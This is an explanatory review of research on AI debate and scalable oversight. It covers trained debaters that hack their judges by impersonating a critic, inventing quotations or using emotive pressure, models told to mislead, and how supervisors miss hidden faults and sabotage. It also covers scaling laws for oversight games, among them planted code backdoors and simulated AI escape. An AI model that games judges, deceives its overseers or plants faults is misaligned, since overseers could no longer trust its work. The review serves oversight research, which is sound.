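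The proposer then reviewed its own solution. It wrote that the critic could find no flaws, although this run had no critic, and that the judge would find the argument easy to follow. The real judge repeated the argument and accepted the answer. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the proposer's solutions impersonated the judge or a critic in this way, and by 60% almost all of them did. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

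Learning to please the judge also carried over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics did. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge has much the same weaknesses on every problem, while mathematical skills are more specific. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) similarly distinguishes hacks that depend on one particular answer, which stay within the training problems, from hacks that exploit an answer's form, which spread beyond them. A panel of judges only partly fixes this, because its members often share the same errors.

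With a critic present, the proposer stopped impersonating anyone, although it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. In one debate, it gave a minimum for an expression in three positive numbers. The critic pointed out in fewer than 100 words that the proposer's equation has only one real solution at the claimed minimum, so the three numbers cannot exist. The judge ruled against the proposer.

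Many other objections were much worse. The critic quibbled over wording, such as whether "numbers" meant real or complex ones. It also used bold type and capital letters, and demanded that the judge reject the solution. In some runs, it was told to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely later, because it received reward only for defeating the proposer.

Kenton and colleagues can tolerate a critic that objects to almost everything because they keep only the proposer's first answer after training. They want the critic to act like a determined defence lawyer and make the strongest possible case, whether or not it is true. The supervisor of the data filter has one patch to judge and needs a different kind of critic, because an objection from this one is very weak evidence of a fault. A company therefore could not simply take this critic out of training and use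 it to review code.

### The limit on the critic's words

These results depend on limiting each objection to 50, 100 or 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, the objections grew long, the critic won on almost every problem, and the proposer's accuracy fell sharply. The judge was biased towards longer text. The critic also has an advantage because it can adapt its objection to the solution, while the proposer has to prepare for any objection. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless something restrains the players.

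The word limit is crude because some arguments need more words than others. A debater could explain the filter's 500-character shortcut in 50 words, but a statistical case against the patch that shifts the classifier's scores might need several hundred. A shorter version could leave out what the judge needs to check it.

Kenton and colleagues also used the correct answers to find out what limited the critic. It learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. So the critic could learn to recognise wrong answers, but persuading the judge was harder. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too erratic to learn from, or that the judge changed its verdict too rarely.

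### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

Kenton and colleagues next weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. When the proposer trained alone, it hacked this judge sooner. Adding a critic helped, and letting the proposer reply to the critic helped more. With the reply, the proposer became nearly as accurate as it had with the normal judge and a single objection. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the judge's weakness from the effect of the gap in ability between the judge and the debaters.

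The reply had no benefit with the normal judge. This fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that rebuttals rarely change an individual verdict, and somewhat supports their suggestion that rebuttals might still be useful in training.

The extra round did not make the debates more honest. The critic invented quotations and claimed the proposer had misread the problem, and the proposer answered with accusations in capital letters. The judge still focused more on the mathematics than it did without the reply.

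### Models with instructions to mislead

In another test, the proposer had instructions to give a convincing wrong answer. It did so at first, though it sometimes wrote openly that it was supposed to be wrong. With training, it went back to solving the problems despite the instructions and reached about its usual peak accuracy, with or without a critic, probably because solving a problem was the easier way to win. Its accuracy recovered even when the critic also had instructions to mislead and the judge was the weakened one. But that critic kept inventing errors, and the judge kept accepting them.

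Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test. A model that gives wrong answers to every problem loses reward constantly, so training has many chances to correct it. An AI that writes good patches for everything except the data filter would lose very little reward, and the experiment provides no evidence about such an AI.

### When the critic attacks everything

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained a proposer and a critic on competition mathematics. The debaters were copies of a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, and the judge was a Llama model with 8 billion. The proposer's answers improved more than in consultancy training, but less than in training with rewards from the answer key.

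However, the judge's decisions got worse. In the version with a rebuttal, where the critic also spoke last, the judge began to reject many more correct solutions after about 50 training steps. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong, emotive language. Sometimes it first agreed that the solution looked correct, then attacked it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. A judge as strong as the debaters got worse in the same way, but more slowly.

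The proposer could still improve because training compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. It would be useless for reviewing patches because it rejects four out of five correct solutions. But correct solutions still receive four times as much reward as wrong ones on average, so training favours them.

This works only while the proposer's attempts receive different rewards. If the critic gets the judge to reject every solution, the rewards are all the same and the proposer has nothing to learn from. That may partly explain why accuracy collapsed in the DeepMind runs without a word limit.

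### Selecting the best of many answers

Gould and colleagues (2026), of the research group Arcadia Alignment, used best-of-*n* selection as a substitute for training. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker Qwen model then scored how likely each solution was to be right, given each exchange.

The model itself never changes. The proposer draws *n* solutions at random and submits the one with the highest score, so a larger *n* imitates more training. If there are *N* solutions and rank *N* has the highest score, the chance of submitting the solution with rank *r* is

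(*r*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ

With 50 solutions, the proposer has a 2% chance of submitting the one the judge scores highest when *n* is 1, and an 18% chance when *n* is 10. The critic can likewise choose the critique that lowers the judge's score most.

On programming problems, selecting solutions without a critic raised the judge's scores but lowered the share of correct programs. Adding a critique removed this effect, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. Giving the proposer more room to think did not produce the same gain. For formal proofs in the language Lean, however, the rebuttal lowered accuracy, and extra thinking helped more than debate.

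Selecting the strongest critiques was barely more helpful than using ordinary ones. In a follow-up analysis, averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques helped much more than picking the most damaging one, except on programming problems with a rebuttal. Ordinary critiques may therefore be enough for some tasks.

Strong critiques did help on some of the programming problems, usually by giving a case that the program got wrong. One program had to calculate how many random steps it takes, on average, to visit every point in a network. The winning critique considered a centre with two outer points. It claimed that the correct average was 4, while the program gave 6, and the judge's confidence in the program fell to zero. The correct average is 5, because the first step from the centre reaches one outer point and reaching the other takes four more on average. The program was wrong,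 but the critique persuaded the judge with an incorrect figure. The judge answered with a single word, so it had no room to check the calculation.

### Why the results differ

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues | Gould and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Training | Training | Best-of-*n* selection |
| Limit on each critique | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens, or several hundred words | One to three paragraphs |
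| Effect of a critic on the proposer | More accurate, and stable | More accurate with the weaker judge | More accurate on most tasks |
| Effect on the judge | Stayed accurate for longer | Rejected more correct solutions | Less hacking by the proposer |
| Optimised critic or fixed critic | Fixed critic no better than none | No comparison | Little difference |

The first two experiments agree more than they first appear to. Kenton and colleagues saw the same kind of judge hacking when they let the critic write without a word limit. The limit probably explains much of the difference between the results, though Wells and colleagues also let the critic speak last in the version where the judge did worst.

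Kenton and colleagues emphasise another difference: the Qwen model could already solve most of its easier problems before training. They think this led Wells and colleagues to weaken it by limiting how much it could write. Wells and colleagues also report only one small run of each version, so their results are better evidence of how a critic can hack a judge than of how much debate improves the proposer.

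The disagreement about whether the critic needs training is harder to settle. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that a fixed critic was no better than no critic, and concluded that the two players must learn together. Gould and colleagues, however, found that a fixed critic did about as well as an optimised one.

One likely reason is that best-of-*n* selection can only choose among outputs the model already produces. Training can gradually make rare behaviour common, as it did with the impersonated judge, and a fixed critic may be unable to counter a trick that did not exist when the developer chose the critic. Gould and colleagues accept that their method could miss hacks that work on every question. They also used only 28 questions in the main experiment, so noise could hide a small benefit from optimising the critic. Kenton and colleagues' evidence is more relevant because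 they trained the models, but they give few details about the runs with fixed critics.

### Checkable answers and similar models

All three teams used tasks with checkable answers, because they needed to know whether the proposer was really improving. Developers most need AI judges for work that has no answer key, such as research plans. A judge may find it harder to recognise a plausible but empty argument in such work than in mathematics.

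A patch may be easier to debate than a mathematics problem in one respect. The DeepMind judge had to decide only whether the final answer was right, and a solution with a faulty step can still end in the right number, so the judge might have to solve the problem itself even after the critic had found a real error. But when a patch is supposed to change nothing else, a judge can reject it if the old and new filters treat even one pair of web pages differently.

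The judge and debaters in the DeepMind experiment also came from the same model family. They may share blind spots, so the judge could miss the same errors as the debaters. They may also reason alike, which could make the arguments easier for the judge to follow than for a person. Human judges have weaknesses too, including prior beliefs that Carro and colleagues think advanced AIs may learn to exploit. But Kenton and colleagues expect a kind of training in which people would mainly write the rules of the debate and audit the results.

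Debate training also relies on both models trying to win. Kenton and colleagues accept that already misaligned models could cooperate to fool the judge, so they want debate training to begin before the models would do this. If the AI that wrote the filter patch were already a saboteur, a critic copied from it might not mention the 500-character line.

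## Human judges who already hold a belief

The supervisor of the data filter probably has an opinion about the patch before any debate starts. They expect a good patch if they have merged a hundred good ones from the same AI, or a fault if they once had to repair its work. Because of confirmation bias, people tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe and to give it more weight. A debate presents arguments for both sides, so it could correct the supervisor's belief or just supply better reasons for keeping it. The experiments with hidden stories could not show which happens, because the judges had not read the stories and so had no prior opinion about them.

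### Beliefs about unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues recorded people's beliefs before the debate. They chose ten developments in science and technology that many people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules and 3D-printed organs. For each, they wrote a true and a false general claim, then ten pairs of narrower claims that fit them. For example, someone who thinks nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably doubt that the United States restricted an existing market for supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s.

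Participants recruited online first chose between the two general claims. They then chose between two narrower ones and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Next they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns each of up to 100 words, and chose again. Each person judged only one debate. In the consultancy version, participants questioned a single copy of the model that defended one of the two claims.

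About half of the debate judges began with the wrong general belief. Where the groups with right and wrong beliefs were uneven, the researchers randomly dropped responses from the larger one. Otherwise, a debate that merely confirmed judges' beliefs would look accurate if most of them had started out right.

The table shows how many judges chose the right narrower claim before and after.

| Judges' general belief | Debate | Consultancy |
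|---|---|---|
| Right | 61.7% → 70.2% | 60.4% → 58.3% |
| Wrong | 20.0% → 44.4% | 37.5% → 34.4% |
| All | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

The study includes 507 human judgments, but only 92 are in the debate column and 80 in the consultancy column. The overall gain from debate is statistically significant (p = 0.028 after correcting for the number of tests), but the gains within the two belief groups are not. Debate judges finished nine points ahead of consultancy judges, which could easily be chance in groups of this size.

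The changes of mind are more convincing evidence for debate. Of the 54 debate judges who began with the wrong answer, 19 switched to the right one, and only 4 of the 38 who began with the right answer gave it up. Among judges who heard a consultant argue one side, 16 of the 39 who began wrong switched to the right answer, and 18 of the 41 who began right abandoned it. These judges changed their minds about equally often whether they had been right or wrong. Their confidence rose from 57 to 73 on the scale, but they were no more accurate.

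Debate corrected more people than it misled, but those who started with the wrong general belief still did worse than chance. Their beliefs may have been fairly weak. The general belief matched the narrower answer only 67% of the time, and average confidence before the debate was 58. The experiment is therefore better evidence about correcting guesses than about changing firm convictions.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether a correction carries over to related questions. Another 89 people read a debate about one narrower claim and then answered a question about a different claim on the same topic. They were right 58% of the time, but the 95% interval runs from 49% to 67%, so they may have been guessing.

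### Claims that people argue about

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views of the COVID-19 pandemic and 34 sceptics as judges. The judges assessed claims that experts had checked against scientific articles, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. Copies of GPT-4o debated the claims over three rounds, citing references, and the judges could ask questions.

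| Judges' view of COVID-19 | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. Consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics somewhat more accurate, so debate's lead over consultancy was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics. The lead among sceptics is not statistically significant. The paper's summary reports these leads as improvements, which makes debate look much more useful to mainstream judges than to sceptics.

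The two groups were almost equally accurate before the debate, so their views of the pandemic had little effect on how they judged these claims. This makes the study a weaker test of biased judges than it appears. The judges' confidence in their first answers is more informative. Debate corrected 62% of wrong answers held with low confidence, 50% with moderate confidence and 33% with strong confidence. This suggests that debate helps least when the judge is most confident, although the low-confidence group was small.

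About half of the judges who began with the right answer gave it up after a single AI consultant argued for the wrong one. However, the 896 sessions in Rahman and colleagues' study came from 68 people, so the sessions provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

### Can people beat simply trusting the AI?

Consultants in both experiments defended the wrong answer about half the time, but an AI that regularly writes patches is usually right, and its supervisor knows this. Recchia and colleagues tested this more realistic case in the confirmation-bias study led by Modulo Research.

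In the main experiment, 106 freelancers in Britain each answered 48 questions over several weeks. Each question had two options, and the topics were contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave an initial probability, then saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knowing that the model was usually but not always right. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

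GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants averaged 74% without the research questions and 73% with them, so neither group did better than someone who accepted every answer. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and the experiment had a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of about eight points, so a large benefit is unlikely.

Research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though by less than when it was right. Many took finding no contradiction as support for the answer. One participant wrote of having "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". For the 12 problems GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought that on average only 39% of its research questions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

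Finding no contradiction is often only weak evidence that a belief is correct. Suppose the supervisor is 90% sure that the patch is sound, and an afternoon's search has a 30% chance of finding a serious fault if there is one. If the search finds nothing, the supervisor's confidence should rise only to about 93%.

The 71% that assisted people scored in an earlier experiment combines two groups totaling 192 people. Those who only talked to the model were right 69% of the time, significantly below the model's own 75%. Those who first read short arguments for both answers scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model. In the longer version of the paper, Recchia and colleagues report that the two-sided arguments helped when the model was wrong. This is encouraging for patches, because the company needs a supervisor for the cases in which the model is wrong.

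Neither experiment tested a debate with several rounds, so they provide little evidence about that format. But Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges with an oversight method had beaten open consultancy with a frontier model. Carro and colleagues did not test open consultancy, but it would probably have been hard to beat in their experiment too, because five commercial models, asked directly, were right about 85% to 93% of the time on the same science claims, while people were right 57.6% of the time after a debate.

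### Models as judges

Debate did not reliably improve those models' judgments, although they would seem to be better judges than people. Carro and colleagues tested each model with its own beliefs, then with instructions to hold either the right or the wrong general belief.

| Judge | Own beliefs | Planted beliefs, half of them wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4% | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 79.0% | 52.3% → 50.8% |
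| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.9% | 53.8% → 60.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |

When the models judged with their own beliefs, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, and Claude Sonnet 4's decline narrowly missed significance (p = 0.068). The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72% to 48%. When the beliefs were planted, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved significantly. Claude Sonnet 4 moved slightly further towards whichever belief it was given, so its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% when the belief was right and fell from 13% to 8% when it was wrong.

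Planted beliefs are an imperfect substitute for real ones. The model was told to hold a view and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so its answer may depend on how it balances the two. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when it has to overturn a belief. That would also explain why model judges gained more in debates about stories hidden from them.

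### Trusting or distrusting the author of the patch

A supervisor who trusts an AI holds the right belief when the patch is sound and the wrong one when it is faulty. After a debate, human judges were correct 70% of the time if their general belief was right and 44% of the time if it was wrong. As a rough guide, if the same rates applied to patches, a trusting supervisor would accept 70% of sound patches and catch 44% of faulty ones, while a distrustful supervisor would accept 44% of sound patches and catch 70% of faulty ones.

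This is only an illustration, since the participants judged facts about the world, not the work of an AI they knew. Trust in an AI may be harder to correct than a belief about a fact, because it affects how a person reads every line of the AI's explanation. Distrust may also spread to the critic, especially if it is a copy of the same model.

Ideally the judge would not know which answer the AI favours, but that is impossible here because the AI submitted the patch and says it is safe. The company could still ask the supervisor to record a verdict and confidence level before the debate, and show the critic's objection before the proposer's explanation. None of these studies tested that order. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even a debater who tells only the truth chooses which true claims to present and how to frame them.

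### Panels of judges

Several judges might cancel out each other's errors. If three judges are each right with probability *p*, independently of one another, a majority of them is right with probability

3*p*² − 2*p*³

After the experiment, Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three from people who had separately read the same debate. A simple majority vote was right in 62.5% of the groups, up from 43.1% before the debate. When each vote counted in proportion to the judge's confidence, the figure was 65.3%, up from 45.8%. Both gains are significant, but after the debate the weighted vote was right in only two more groups than the simple majority.

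Most of the improvement came from the debate. In the three experiments that supplied these judges, about 59% of individual answers after a debate were right. By the formula, a vote among three such judges would be right 63% of the time, so voting adds only a few points.

Voting helps only if the judges are better than chance, a condition of the Condorcet jury theorem, which *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (2022) describes as resting on a knife's edge. As a group grows, its majority becomes almost certain to be right if each judge is right more than half the time, and almost certain to be wrong if each is right less than half the time. Three independent judges who are each right 44% of the time reach the right verdict 41% of the time, and 101 of them reach it only about 11% of the time. The experiment shows the same danger on a small scale, as confidence-weighted votes were right in 86% of the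 groups where most members had begun with the right general belief, but in only 44% of the groups where most had begun with the wrong one.

Discussion did not solve this. When people talked in small groups after the debate, accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2% while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Panels of seven model judges were no better than panels of three. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach agreement, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44% after discussion. Discussion helped only in seven-member panels that mixed models and personalities, where accuracy rose from 58% to 64%. The experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

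Pooling scores instead of votes also lets a single faulty model judge distort the standard pooled score by an unlimited amount, as Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky prove in *RoPoLL*.

In the filter example, three engineers who all admire the AI would judge the patch little better than one of them would alone. A better panel would include someone who distrusts the AI, and its members would vote before discussing the patch. Even this panel could fail if none of its members understood the fault.

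### Accepting only on passed checks

A more radical remedy is to give persuasion no weight. In the protocol from *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (September 2026), a person questions one AI about a fixed claim and counts only the checks they carry out themselves as evidence. The person accepts the claim once enough checks have passed, and rejects it if a check fails or time runs out first.

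Two numbers determine how much a passed check is worth. Let *q* be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check done correctly, and *c* the lowest chance that the person does the check correctly. A false claim then passes with probability at most

*b* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

The evidence starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/*b*. The person accepts the claim only once the evidence reaches 20, which keeps the risk of accepting a false claim at or below 5%. This guarantee holds whatever the AI writes, as long as *q* and *c* are correct for every check.

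The supervisor could check the filter by comparing its old and new versions on 6,000 random documents. This comparison would miss a fault as common as the 500-character shortcut about 5% of the time. If the supervisor does such a check correctly 95% of the time, *b* is 0.0975. One pass brings the evidence to about 10 and a second brings it to about 105, so two passes are enough. If the patch is sound and the AI supplies everything the checks need, the supervisor accepts it at least 90% of the time.

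A trusting supervisor therefore can't accept the patch early just because the explanation was good, and a distrustful one can't reject it early unless a check fails. The supervisor may still ask how the patch works, but the answers don't count toward the score. Because those answers could steer the supervisor away from the fault, the protocol can select a fixed share of the checks at random.

Weak checks make the method impractical. In one of the paper's examples, an AI claims that a conference schedule meets all 100 of its requirements. If only one fails, correctly checking one at random has a 1 in 100 chance of finding it. An organiser who checks one random requirement at a time and is right 90% of the time needs more than 300 passes to accept the schedule with the same 5% risk.

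Nobody has tested the protocol with people. The paper's simulations used a second language model that could accept answers on its own judgment, without the required checks. On very hard exam questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 32% of another model's wrong first answers unchanged, compared with 25% of its right ones. This shows why accepting answers on judgment alone is risky, but it does not test whether requiring the checks would help.

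The supervisor's beliefs could also affect the checks. The 95% reliability must hold for the second check even if the first went wrong, but a supervisor who mistakenly runs every document outside its usual batch will make the same mistake twice. The choice of check matters too. Random documents would almost never expose a saboteur who lets through only a few chosen documents, and a supervisor who trusts the AI may never think to test for that.

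## How success falls as the gap in ability grows

The AI that writes patches for the data filter will probably be stronger next year, while the supervisor will be much the same. An experiment with one or two pairings of judge and debaters shows little about how quickly oversight gets worse as the gap in ability widens. Engels, Baek and colleagues tried to measure this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) by having 14 language models play games against one another. Each model took turns as the supervisor and as the adversary trying to get past it.

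They rated the models with the Elo system, which comes from chess. If the supervisor has rating *G* and the adversary has rating *H*, the supervisor wins with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + 10ᵈ), where *d* = (*H* − *G*) / 400

With equal ratings, each side wins half the time. A supervisor 200 points behind wins 24% of games, and one 400 points behind wins 9%.

Each model also has a general rating from Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers. Engels and colleagues use this rating as a rough measure of overall ability and ask how much a model's skill in a particular game increases as the rating rises.

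### From general ability to skill

They expected this relationship to have three parts. Below some general rating *g*₁, a model can hardly play the game, and its skill stays at a low level *E*₁. Between *g*₁ and a higher rating *g*₂, skill rises in a straight line:

skill = *E*₁ + α(*g* − *g*₁)

If α is 0.5, for example, 100 more points of general ability add 50 points of skill. Above *g*₂, extra ability makes no difference.

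A counting game showed all three parts. Players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by bringing the total to 1, 6, 11 and 16, so a model that has found this strategy cannot improve further.

Engels and colleagues then fitted such lines to four oversight games. The last column below gives the supervisor's estimated chance of success against an adversary 400 points higher in general ability, if the supervisor can get help from models of intermediate strength (explained below).

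| Game | The supervisor's task | Effect of greater general ability | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two models argue | Judges improve, debaters do not | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly an enemy | Both sides improve, supervisors faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a fault hidden in a program | Both sides improve, adversaries faster | 10.0% |
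| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Supervisors improve, adversaries hardly do | 9.4% |

### Why debate came first

Debate has the highest success rate mostly because of its rules. A judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, so debate's 51.7% success rate is barely better than chance. In the other games, a supervisor who plays at random almost never wins.

Stronger debaters did not win more often with a given judge, probably because each faced an equally strong opponent, so improving both debaters does no obvious harm. Stronger judges picked the right answer more often on three of the four sets of questions.

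Success still falls as the gap grows, because the adversary's skill rises while the supervisor's stays the same. Intermediate models offset some of this, but each adds another point at which oversight can fail. The blog post *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, which shares its title with the paper, reports that success quickly approaches zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points. In debate, however, the success rate levels off near 50%.

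These estimates for a 400-point gap are projections from the fitted lines. The 14 models have general ratings from 1103 to 1377, so no two are more than 274 points apart. The main debate line also comes from only 20 questions.

The 10.0% for Backdoor Code, the game most like the filter example, depends heavily on the projection. The adversary had to change a program so that it passed its tests but failed on one chosen input. Among the models tested, even the strongest adversaries did not clearly win more than half their games against the weakest supervisors. Stronger adversaries did better because more of their faults worked as intended, and supervisors found the working ones no harder to spot. This source of improvement must run out once nearly every fault works, so the 10.0% may be too pessimistic. But a much stronger AI might learn to write subtler faults, which these models did not do.

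### Supervising in steps

Nested oversight aims to bridge a large gap in ability in several small steps. A trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted supervisor of the next, and so on up to the model that people want to use.

If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all *n* steps succeed with probability *p*ⁿ. With five steps at 90% each, all five succeed only 59% of the time. But using more steps narrows the gap at each one, which raises *p*.

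Suppose the final model is 800 points above the first supervisor in general ability, and each extra point of ability adds one point of skill for supervisors and adversaries alike. Suppose also that a supervisor has a 400-point advantage in skill over an equally able adversary.

| Number of steps | Gap in general ability at each step | Chance that one step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
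| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | 85% | 27% |
| 20 | 40 | 89% | 9% |

Four steps is the best number here. The chance of success at each step cannot exceed 91%, the supervisor's chance against an equal, so steps beyond the fourth lower the overall chance of success more than they raise it.

Without the 400-point advantage, one step succeeds about 1% of the time and two steps slightly less often, so nesting does not help. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best whenever supervisor and adversary would be evenly matched at equal ability and both gain skill at the rate assumed here. In games that strongly favour the supervisor, the best number of steps approaches about one for every 174 points.

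For Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the best number of steps rises with the gap. In Backdoor Code, two steps are best for a limited range of gaps and one step is best for larger gaps, because adversaries gain skill faster than supervisors and eventually overtake them.

The steps may not be independent. If a small fault gets through at one step and makes the next supervisor less reliable, the chance of overall success is lower than *p*ⁿ. If the same few kinds of fault defeat every supervisor, failures tend to occur together and the chance is higher. The calculation also treats a model as fully trustworthy once it has passed.

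Engels and colleagues compare their results with American safety standards, which require nuclear reactors to have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year. Even a 1% chance of failure would be far too high if a company had to repeat the process for many systems and could not recover from a failure. The chance of at least one failure would reach about 50% after 69 repetitions.

### The gap or the judge

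All of this assumes that success depends on the gap in ability. A weak judge might instead be easy to fool whatever model it faces. The experiment in which Kenton and colleagues weakened a judge fits both explanations.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, separated them by training two small proposers against different judges. The proposers had 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the eight judges had between 0.6 and 8 billion, forming 12 proposer-judge pairs. The proposers solved school mathematics problems and earned reward when the judge marked an answer correct, with no critic involved.

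Wang measured a judge's quality, *Q*, before training. It is the chance that the judge gives a higher score to a random correct answer from the proposer than to a random wrong one, so a judge who guesses has a *Q* of 0.5. The depth of hacking is

(*f* − *f*₀) / (1 − *f*₀)

where *f*₀ is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts before training and *f* is the share it accepts late in training. One judge went from accepting 26.5% of wrong answers to about 86%, which is a depth of roughly 0.8.

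Across the 12 pairs, better judges tended to be less deeply fooled, with a correlation of −0.69 between judge quality and depth (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation between depth and the judge's lead over the proposer was weaker, at −0.30, and its interval included zero.

Before training any model against the judge with 3 billion parameters (3B), Wang had also chosen two comparisons that both include that judge. If the gap in ability is what matters, the judge with the larger lead in each comparison should hold out at least as long as the other judge.

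| Comparison | Proposer and judge | Judge's lead | Judge's quality | Steps until depth reached 0.5 | Later depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5B and 3B | 2.40 | 0.844 | 26 | 0.82 |
| First | 1.5B and 7B | 1.49 | 0.873 | 90 | 0.41 |
| Second | 0.5B and 1.5B | 1.76 | 0.740 | 19 | 0.98 |
| Second | 1.5B and 3B | 0.99 | 0.808 | 37 | 0.65 |

The opposite happened both times. The judge with the larger lead gave way sooner and more completely, and it was the lower-quality judge.

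This is a real problem for the gap explanation, but it does not settle the matter. Wang defines the judge's lead as

ln(*Q* / (1 − *Q*)) − ln(*A* / (1 − *A*))

where *A* is the proposer's accuracy. There were only two proposers, so the second term takes only two values, and for either proposer a better judge always has a larger lead. Twelve pairs are too few to separate two measures that are so closely linked, and the interval for the difference between their correlations with depth reaches zero. Each pair had only two to four training runs.

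The judges were also at least as large as the proposer in 11 of the 12 pairs, whereas scalable oversight concerns judges weaker than the proposer. The one smaller judge came from a different model family and solved about as many problems as the proposer. A gap in ability might matter only when the proposer is much stronger than the judge, and this experiment could not have detected that.

Experiments with larger models give some support to Wang's view. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained proposers with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters against one weak judge that marked medical answers against a checklist. Three stronger models checked the points that each proposer had newly learned to earn. They unanimously rejected about 39% of these points at first, and that share rose by about 25 percentage points for all three sizes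 of proposer. In the main experiments, which used the smallest proposer, a stronger judge awarded about a seventh as many undeserved points as the weak one.

Some evidence points the other way. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained models to write stories. When the judges reasoned before answering, the quality of the largest proposer's stories peaked at about training step 130, compared with step 320 for a proposer half its size. This could mean that stronger proposers find a judge's weaknesses sooner. When the judges gave only a verdict, however, larger proposers wrote better stories.

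### More convincing without being more correct

A judge can also fail on problems it can solve. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a model answer school mathematics problems, judge its own answers and train on the verdicts. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed near 20%. Accuracy was low because the instructions discouraged the model from reasoning before it answered. When the model could reason freely, it was right far more often, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy was only about nine percentage points.

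The wrong answers also fooled other judges. A model with 14 billion parameters accepted 77% of them after training, up from 57%. A panel of three models from different families accepted an answer only if all three agreed, but the share of wrong answers it accepted still rose from 44% to 65%.

Yet the original judge could solve 93% of these problems by itself. Telling it to recompute the answer did not help much, and it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers in a sample of 128 problems. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the proposed one, it accepted only 1.2%, even though the proposed answer was visible throughout. Seeing a plausible answer had apparently stopped it from using its ability to solve the problems.

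How well the remedy works depends on the judge's ability. If the judge works independently, it accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake, so its rate of false acceptance cannot exceed its own error rate. That limit is 7% for a judge that solves 93% of the problems and 70% for one that solves 30%. On programming problems, writing an answer first helped a judge with 8 billion parameters but made one with 1.7 billion slightly worse. The remedy is therefore least useful where people most need it, when the proposer is far more capable than the judge.

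### Narrow the gap or improve the judge

Using a better AI judge makes sense on either view, since it improves the judging and narrows the gap. The views differ on whether it helps to limit the proposer's ability. A company could do this by having an older, weaker AI write the filter patch, or by moving to stronger models in smaller steps. This would make the same supervisor more reliable if the gap is what matters, but may bring little benefit if the judge's own quality matters.

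In Wang's experiment, a weaker proposer gave no clear protection. Both proposers fooled the 7B judge about equally, and the smaller one fooled the 3B judge more. But these proposers only stumbled on answers the judge liked. A weaker AI might still be safer if the worry is sabotage, because it may be unable to design a fault the supervisor would miss.

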